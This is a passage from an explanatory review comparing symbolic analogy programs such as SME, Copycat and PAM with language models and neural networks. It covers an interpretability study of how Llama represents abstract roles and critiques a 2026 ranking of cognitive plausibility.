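Language models and symbolic programs have worked on the same kinds of problem, but no published study appears to have given identical items to both a language model and either SME or Copycat. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, come close by ranking SME, CogSketch and three GPT models on one scale. However, part of the score depends on whether a program contains six mechanisms described in psychological theories. Four of the six come from Gentner's theory, which SME was written to implement. SME can therefore score well for resembling a theory of the mind, without solving more problems.

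Gentner's stories are the closest thing to a shared test for SME and GPT-4. SME rated the analogy above the alternative in four of the five story sets that Skorstad and colleagues encoded, and GPT-4 chose the analogy in 31 of Lewis and Mitchell's 36 trials. But SME received predicates written by a person, while GPT-4 received the stories in English. The tests also used different wrong answers. SME's test used a story with the same characters as the original, while GPT-4's used one with different characters and the same events.

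*Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods on the same stories. In the first, language models answered directly. In the second, a language model extracted and labelled events, then a structural matcher (a new one, not SME) aligned them. The second method did as well as the first or better. This suggests that explicit mapping can still add something to a language model, but it doesn't show how SME would have performed.

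Copycat could not handle most of the letter-string problems in these studies, because its rules cover only changes to a single letter. Its alphabet is also part of the Slipnet, so someone would have to rewrite the program for each new letter order. SME and ACME could handle a scrambled alphabet, because a modeller can write SUCCESSOR(n, t) as easily as SUCCESSOR(u, t). Their success would be little evidence of the programs' ability, though, because the modeller would have done the part that was difficult for GPT-4.

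### How a network represents a role

A language model's answer doesn't reveal how the model found it. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked inside Llama3-70B, a model whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, while it solved a very simple kind of analogy. Each problem gives two examples of a pattern and the start of a third:

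cup tree cup, lamp fish lamp, door rain ?

The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "door". Other problems use the pattern ABB, as in "tree cup cup". Yang and colleagues picked the words at random so the model could not rely on which words usually go together, and it still answered 95% of the problems correctly.

To solve such a problem, a network has to keep track of which word has which role, which is the binding problem that LISA handled by timing. Yang and colleagues found that Llama did it with three groups of attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another:

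1. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers of the network, compare the last word of each example with the two before it. They pass on which position matched, and much less about the word itself. The result works like a variable, A or B.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, use the variables in the examples to predict which one comes next.
3. Retrieval heads, in the later layers, find the word that has this role in the unfinished example and produce it as the answer.

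Finding activity that looks like a variable doesn't prove that the model uses it. The researchers therefore copied activity from one problem into another and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. They designed the two problems so that the words alone could not explain a change:

| | An example | Unfinished part | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First problem (ABA) | cup tree cup | door rain ? | door |
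| Second problem (ABB) | tree cup cup | rain door ? | door |

The example ends in "cup" in both problems, and the answer to both is "door". If a head encoded only words, copying its activity from the second problem into the first should not change the answer. If it encoded the role, the first problem should then follow the ABB pattern, and the answer should change from "door" to "rain".

Yang and colleagues measured the change with the scores that the model gives to each possible next word:

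effect = (rain − door, after copying) − (rain − door, before copying)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model at first gives "rain" a score of 2 and "door" a score of 7, and that after copying the scores are 6 and 3. The score for "rain" minus the score for "door" rises from −5 to 3, so the effect is 8. A few heads had large effects, and they were in the expected layers. A similar test, which kept the pattern and swapped the two words in the unfinished part, identified the retrieval heads.

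The researchers also switched heads off. Switching off the heads with the largest effects quickly brought the probability of the correct answer to zero. They had to switch off almost all of the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers to get the same result. Together, the two tests show that the model depends on these heads for this task and that changing their activity changes its answer in a predictable way.

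The variables are not perfectly abstract, because the first two groups of heads also keep some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why a model's reasoning sometimes depends on what a problem is about. The task is also very simple by SME's standards, with a single relation, sameness, and no statements about other statements, so the results don't show that Llama aligns systems of causes when it compares two stories.

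### What makes a network learn roles

Yang and colleagues left open whether these mechanisms come from the network's design or its training. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the same two patterns. For each network, they computed the average activity for role A and for role B, then subtracted one average from the network's activity and added the other while it solved a problem. A network that uses roles should then switch to the answer the other pattern would give. The table shows how often this happened.

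| What they varied | Less varied training | More varied training |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Number of different words | 50: 0% | 500 or more: near 100% |
| Number of patterns (with 100 words) | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Share of words that always had the same role | all: near 0% | none: 98% |

The last row is directly relevant to the argument about altered alphabets. When every word always had the same role in training, the networks could get the right answers by memorising which words were A and which were B. They did almost perfectly on new problems of the same kind. But when Li and Webb reversed the roles, networks trained on a small vocabulary failed, while those trained on a larger one still succeeded. Two networks can therefore score equally well on familiar material when only one has learned the relation, which is why Lewis and Mitchell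 wanted to test models on unfamiliar material.

The network's design mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features that seemed important for handling variables, including the usual way of comparing words, and the networks still learned to use roles. Even a plain network without attention heads learned to do this. Like Llama, the small networks had symbol abstraction heads, but they applied the pattern to the unfinished example by gradually transforming the stored activity for the two words, without separate induction and retrieval heads.

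## Why research moved to statistical methods, and where structural matching is still used

In 2002 French judged structure-mapping theory and SME to be the most influential work on modelling analogy. Turney repeated this judgement in *Similarity of Semantic Relations*, his 2006 paper on the method behind LRME. But he added that research had concentrated on the mapping as a whole, and that SME's way of judging whether two relations were alike was "somewhat rudimentary". Within a few years, most new work on comparing individual relations used word statistics or trained networks.

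Some researchers explained in their papers why they changed methods. Other explanations come from critics of the older programs or from hindsight, and a weakness that a critic finds in a program isn't always why people stopped using it.

### The cost of writing predicates

The best-documented reason for the move to statistical methods is the work of preparing input for structural matching. Turney presented LRME as an attempt to avoid complex hand-written descriptions, and he doubted that SME's newer helper programs had eliminated this work. In 2008, CogSketch users still had to identify the parts of their sketches and label them with terms from a knowledge base. Gizmo produced descriptions of physical systems for SME, but someone had to write the physical model first.

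Keith Holyoak, who had helped design ACME and LISA, came to a similar view. Lu, Ichien and Holyoak called writing descriptions by hand for large datasets "prohibitively labor-intensive" in *Probabilistic Analogical Mapping with Semantic Relation Networks* (2021). They also pointed out that a symbol for a relation carries no degrees of similarity. A program that compares names therefore treats "harm" as no closer to "injure" than to "heal".

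Simple word analogies show the problem most clearly. In "mask is to face as alias is to name", the solver has to work out the unstated relation, which is that a mask conceals a face and an alias conceals a name. SME needs that relation as input, so the person who writes the input has to solve the analogy first. Researchers who worked on whole systems of relations had set these proportional analogies aside as too easy because the format already gives the correspondences.

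Turney had tested his earlier method on 374 such questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. It answered 56% correctly, close to the average applicant's 57%. The best method that compared only the words, not their relations, reached 35%. Donvito and Lieto report that GPT-3 later scored 65.2% on SAT analogies. A symbolic program could take the same test only if someone first wrote predicates for hundreds of unrelated word pairs.

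Preparing SME's inputs has taken less work since then. According to Gentner and Forbus, other systems for language, vision or reasoning have computed most of these inputs over the past two decades. These systems work in subjects for which someone has already built a vocabulary, such as sketches or textbook physics, so they help little with a question about masks and aliases.

### Concepts that people supplied

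Mitchell acknowledged that Copycat could not learn concepts beyond those she and Hofstadter gave it, and she called its design and settings complicated and somewhat ad hoc.

In *Neural Logic Analogy Learning*, Fan and Zhang (2022) tried a neural network on letter strings because, they argued, nobody could write a complete set of rules for all the ways one string can relate to another. Their program, Noan, trains a small network for each problem, using simple facts about the alphabet (a can lead to b, but not to d) and the example given in the problem. The network represents each letter as a vector and learns to carry out AND, OR and NOT on these vectors. It then ranks possible answers by how close each comes to a fixed vector that stands for "true".

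Fan and Zhang compared Noan with two earlier programs, Metacat and Pisa, on problems that other researchers had given to people. Pisa prefers the answer with the simplest description. The table shows how often each program ranked people's most common answer first.

| | Noan | Pisa | Metacat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 problems in which abc changes to abd | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 20 more varied problems | 18 | 11 | 6 |

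The programs differed only on the varied problems, many of which involve changes Metacat's designer did not provide for. In one, abc changes to abbccc, and most people change abcd to abbcccdddd. Only Noan ranked this answer first. In another, abc changes to bac, and people change ijkl to jikl.

This comparison supports the complaint about fixed concepts, but it overstates Noan's ability. Fan and Zhang supplied 20 candidate answers for each problem, so Noan never had to construct one, which is most of what Metacat does. It is also unclear what Noan learned. In logic, "a AND b" means the same as "b AND a", so the notation can't distinguish abc from bac. The trained network must have learned the order of the letters some other way.

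DORA and SAGE both used explicit relations and learned from examples, though people still supplied their initial features or predicates. So the complaint doesn't apply to every such program either.

### Narrow tests and slow searches

Mitchell thought it was hard to tell how much general progress the field had made, because researchers built and tested each system for one kind of problem. This is a fair criticism of SME's handful of stories and Copycat's letter strings, but it applies equally to the networks trained on matrix puzzles, so it can't explain why researchers preferred one approach to the other.

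She proposed testing every system on several kinds of problem that allow little or no practice. One candidate was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of 1,000 coloured-grid puzzles that François Chollet made by hand. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a change, which the solver must apply to a new grid. Chollet kept 600 of the puzzles secret. In a public contest in 2020, the best programs solved about 20% of the secret puzzles with three attempts at each, and none used a method that seemed likely to work elsewhere.

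The amount of computation SME's search required, which Mitchell criticized, is a weak explanation for the shift. SME had used a fast greedy merge since 1990, whereas Turney's later statistical program, LRME, tried every possible mapping, or 362,880 for a problem with nine terms. This was practical because his lists of terms were short.

### Data, benchmarks and language models

Shared benchmarks gave the statistical methods a more lasting advantage. Once Barrett and colleagues had generated more than a million matrix puzzles, any group with a neural network could train on them and compare its score with others'. The SME-based model of Raven's test was hard to test this way because a person had to divide each image into objects before the program began. That is manageable for 60 problems but not for the 200,000 in Barrett and colleagues' test set. The work of preparing descriptions also kept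 symbolic programs out of the comparisons the field used to measure progress.

Deep learning was also succeeding elsewhere. Lu and colleagues describe the networks trained on matrix puzzles as a direct application of the leading technique in AI at the time. Larger text collections and faster computers made such work possible, but they explain less fully why researchers chose to do it.

The shift to statistical methods began before language models arrived. Word vectors became popular in 2013 and the large collections of matrix puzzles appeared in 2018, whereas Webb and colleagues published their tests of GPT-3 in 2022. With language models, a user can type in a story or a puzzle as it stands, without first choosing predicates, listing terms or collecting training problems.

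Gentner and Forbus wrote in 2025 that it was still an open question whether such models could process analogies without help from a symbolic system. Results on letter strings, stories and word puzzles show that the models can solve analogy problems, but it is still unclear whether they do so by aligning systems of relations.

### The defenders' case

Gentner and Forbus claim that learning by analogy has three advantages over deep learning: it is incremental, it needs less data, and people can inspect the result.

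SAGE learns incrementally, adding each new bird or sketch to its generalisations as the example arrives, while a deep network usually learns from a fixed collection before anyone uses it. The difference is smaller for a language model, which can use a new example in its prompt immediately. But GPT-3 lost the general's story as soon as the text left its input, whereas SAGE keeps what it has learned.

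To support the claim about data, Gentner and Forbus cite a 2025 study by Forbus and three colleagues that combines analogy with computer vision to interpret scenes. They don't say how many examples the system needed or which network it outperformed, so their article alone doesn't show how large the advantage is.

Lu and colleagues note that one group trained its networks for matrix puzzles on 21,000 problems from RAVEN and 300,000 from PGM. The SME-based model used no training problems. These counts leave out the work of the SME-based model's designers and the billions of words used to train a language model that solves a new puzzle without any examples.

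A stronger argument for structural matching is that its knowledge can be inspected. Gentner and Forbus point out that SME's score on Raven's test could not have come from answers it had already seen, because SME doesn't train on text from the web and anyone can examine its knowledge. A language model that scores well on a published puzzle may have seen the answers in training.

Inspection also matters for the sketch worksheets, SME's most widespread use, because a student needs to know which part of a drawing is wrong. The worksheets and the Northwestern information kiosk both cover narrow subjects, so writing their predicates takes little work. Researchers have also used SME to recognise sketched objects, answer questions about texts that describe procedures, and reason about everyday physical situations.

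### A network that learned to match structures

Some researchers have tried to combine the two approaches. Crouse, Nakos and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Analogical Matching*, asked whether a neural network could learn SME's job. Forbus was one of the authors. Their Analogical Matching Network receives two descriptions in predicate notation and works as follows:

1. It replaces the name of each predicate with a random label, using the same label wherever that predicate occurs. This forces the network to rely on structure and lets it handle words it has never encountered.
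2. It lists the pairs of items whose structures look alike.
3. It adds these pairs to the mapping one at a time, comparing each candidate with the pairs already chosen, until it selects a stop signal.
4. It picks the unmatched statements in the base that should become candidate inferences.

The random labels make the results vary, so the program runs 16 times and keeps the mapping that agrees best with the others. The network has to learn one-to-one mapping and parallel connectivity from examples, because nothing in the program enforces them.

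Crouse and colleagues trained the network on 100,000 artificial analogies that had no meaning. For each, they generated a random structure, copied it into the base and the target, and built different structures on top of each copy. The correct mapping paired the matching parts of the two copies. They then tested the network on comparisons from earlier SME projects.

| | Average structural score compared with SME's | Mappings without errors | Mappings without errors and with the same score as SME's |
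|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out task | 95.5% | 56.4% | 48.5% |
| Moral dilemmas | 95.8% | 32.9% | 16.4% |
| Geometric analogies | 104.0% | 78.8% | 71.4% |

Crouse and colleagues removed faulty pairs before calculating the scores in the first column, so those scores overstate the quality of the mappings. For the moral dilemmas, the network found nearly as much matching structure as SME, but two-thirds of its mappings contained at least one error. Because the aim was to reproduce SME's results, a score above 100% wasn't an improvement.

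The experiment shows that a network can learn a preference for connected systems without anyone programming it in. It doesn't give users a reason to replace SME, which makes no such errors and needs no training. People must still encode the network's input as predicates, which is the most laborious part of the work. The network's potential advantage is that engineers could train it together with other networks in one system, but Crouse and colleagues did not test this.

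### Learned relations with explicit matching

Lu and colleagues divided the work differently. Their system learns the relations from data and then uses an explicit procedure to match them. It has three parts:

- Word2vec supplies a vector for each word.
- BART, a program that Lu and Holyoak had developed earlier, turns the vectors for two words into a description of their relation. It learned 135 relations, such as category and member or part and whole, typically from about 20 positive and 70 negative examples each. Reversing each relation gives 270. For any pair of words, BART estimates how likely each relation is to hold and how likely the first word is to have the first role in it.
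- PAM (Probabilistic Analogical Mapping) treats each situation as a network, with words as points and relations as the links between them, and looks for the best match between two networks.

The quantity that PAM tries to make large is, in simplified form:

score = Σ m(i, i′) m(j, j′) sim(relation i–j, relation i′–j′) + α Σ m(i, i′) sim(word i, word i′)

Here i and j are words in one situation, i′ and j′ are words in the other, and m(i, i′) is the probability that i corresponds to i′. The first sum rewards mappings that pair similar relations, as Turney's score did. The second rewards pairs of similar words, and α sets its weight. PAM starts with every correspondence equally likely and gradually pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1. Like ACME, it favours one-to-one mapping through many small adjustments.

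Before matching, PAM reduces the weight of any relation that resembles many relations in the other situation. Suppose the task is to match weapon, gun and rifle with mammal, dog and beagle. The relation "a gun is a kind of weapon" fits "a dog is a kind of mammal" and "a beagle is a kind of dog" equally well. A solver has to consider all three words together to find that gun belongs with dog.

Lu and colleagues recruited 1,329 people online and gave each of them one problem of this type. They counted an answer as correct only if all three words matched.

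| | Correct |
|---|---|
| People | 74% |
| BART's relations, matched by PAM | 83% |
| BART's relations, matched by trying every mapping | 69% |

PAM's gain of 14 percentage points over trying every mapping comes from how it weighs relations, since both methods used the same descriptions of them. BART's relations also contributed, because versions that replaced them with simple differences between word vectors did clearly worse.

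The comparison with people is less reliable, because Lu and colleagues chose the α value (0.1) that gave the highest accuracy on these problems, and they suspected that some of the online participants had made little effort. PAM and people were least accurate on the same kinds of word, which is a better sign that they are similar. In category problems, this was the middle word. In problems such as "engine, car, garage" and "fin, fish, ocean", it was the part (the engine or the fin).

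PAM gains this flexibility by giving up some of SME's structure. It has no statements about other statements, so it can't represent the pressure difference as the cause of the flow. It can take short texts as input, using language software to find the important words and linking those that occur in the same sentence. "Dog chases cat" becomes links from dog to chase, chase to cat, and dog to cat. A person still has to help convert the text into links.

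### Networks that prepare the input

Other combinations keep SME and use networks around it or inside it. Gentner and Forbus mention three, though without figures for how much the networks helped:

- In 2016 Chen Liang and colleagues added word vectors to the calculation of SME's structural evaluation score, for a program that learned to recognise paraphrases. This lets the score reflect that "harm" is closer to "injure" than to "heal".
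- In the 2025 system for interpreting scenes, deep networks find the visual components in photographs or video. CogSketch then computes the relations between them, and SME can compare the resulting descriptions. This takes over some of the preparation that people did by hand for Raven's test.
- In 2023 Constantine Nakos and Forbus used a language model together with Companion's own symbolic language system, to improve how well Companion learned by reading.

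Khojasteh and colleagues used a language model to prepare descriptions of stories for a matcher, which is the most direct way to reduce the work of writing predicates. But the descriptions can still be tailored to the analogy, now by the model rather than a researcher. If the model chooses the predicates after reading both stories, it may already have found the analogy, and the matcher then only confirms it.

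Symbolic programs can also help language models. METCL, a program by Antonio Lieto and colleagues, uses formal logic to combine the typical properties of two concepts into a metaphor. Donvito and Lieto report that when researchers gave GPT-4o this output to help it classify metaphors, its precision (the share of its positive answers that were correct) rose from 38% to 55%. Its recall (the share of the correct cases that it found) rose from 34% to 50%. METCL doesn't align structures as SME does, so this result supports symbolic help in general more than structural matching.

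### Ranking the programs as models of the mind

SME also remains in use as a theory of how people think, and for that purpose a high score on a test is not enough. Donvito and Lieto's 2026 ranking tries to measure how plausible each program is as a model of human thought. It combines three criteria:

- Mechanisms count for half of the total. Each program gets credit for containing mechanisms from two psychological theories, Gentner's and the theory that metaphors assign things to categories.
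- Generality counts for a quarter. It covers mathematics, reasoning, vision, language, and the senses and movement.
- Match with people counts for the other quarter. It compares accuracy and, where data exist, patterns of errors.

| | Mechanisms | Generality | Match with people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogSketch | 0.606 | 0.125 | 0.923 | 0.565 |
| SME | 0.606 | 0.063 | 0.923 | 0.549 |
| METCL | 0.407 | 0.125 | 0.714 | 0.413 |
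| Language models | 0.109 | 0.500 | 0.578 | 0.324 |

Donvito and Lieto raised and lowered the weight of each mechanism by 30%, and the ranking on that criterion stayed the same. Language models never overtook SME or CogSketch, and they overtook METCL only when all three criteria counted equally and the senses and movement counted for less. The order is therefore fairly stable under different weights, but the scores themselves may still be unreliable.

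The mechanisms criterion favours SME from the start. No program could score above 0.5 for generality, because half of that criterion covers the senses and movement, and none of the four has a body.

The scores for how closely the systems match people have more serious problems. SME and CogSketch share a single result, from Raven's test, while the score for language models averages nine results from several models and tasks. None of the scores includes response times, although Donvito and Lieto meant to count them. The language models are also old, the newest being GPT-4o.

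Missing data can raise a model's score. Flan-T5, a language model from Google, chose the best story analogy 45% of the time, compared with 86% for people. Llama solved 88% of the problems on a version of Raven's test, compared with 73% for people. Llama was much closer to human accuracy, but Donvito and Lieto gave it a score of 0.436 and gave Flan-T5 0.711. They had no data on Flan-T5's errors, so they left errors out of its score, but they gave Llama the lowest possible mark for its errors.

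That mark contradicts their own statement that Llama, like people, did worse as the matrices became more complex. With full marks for errors, the same formula would give Llama about 0.93, slightly more than CogSketch. Lieto also helped create METCL, one of the programs in the ranking.
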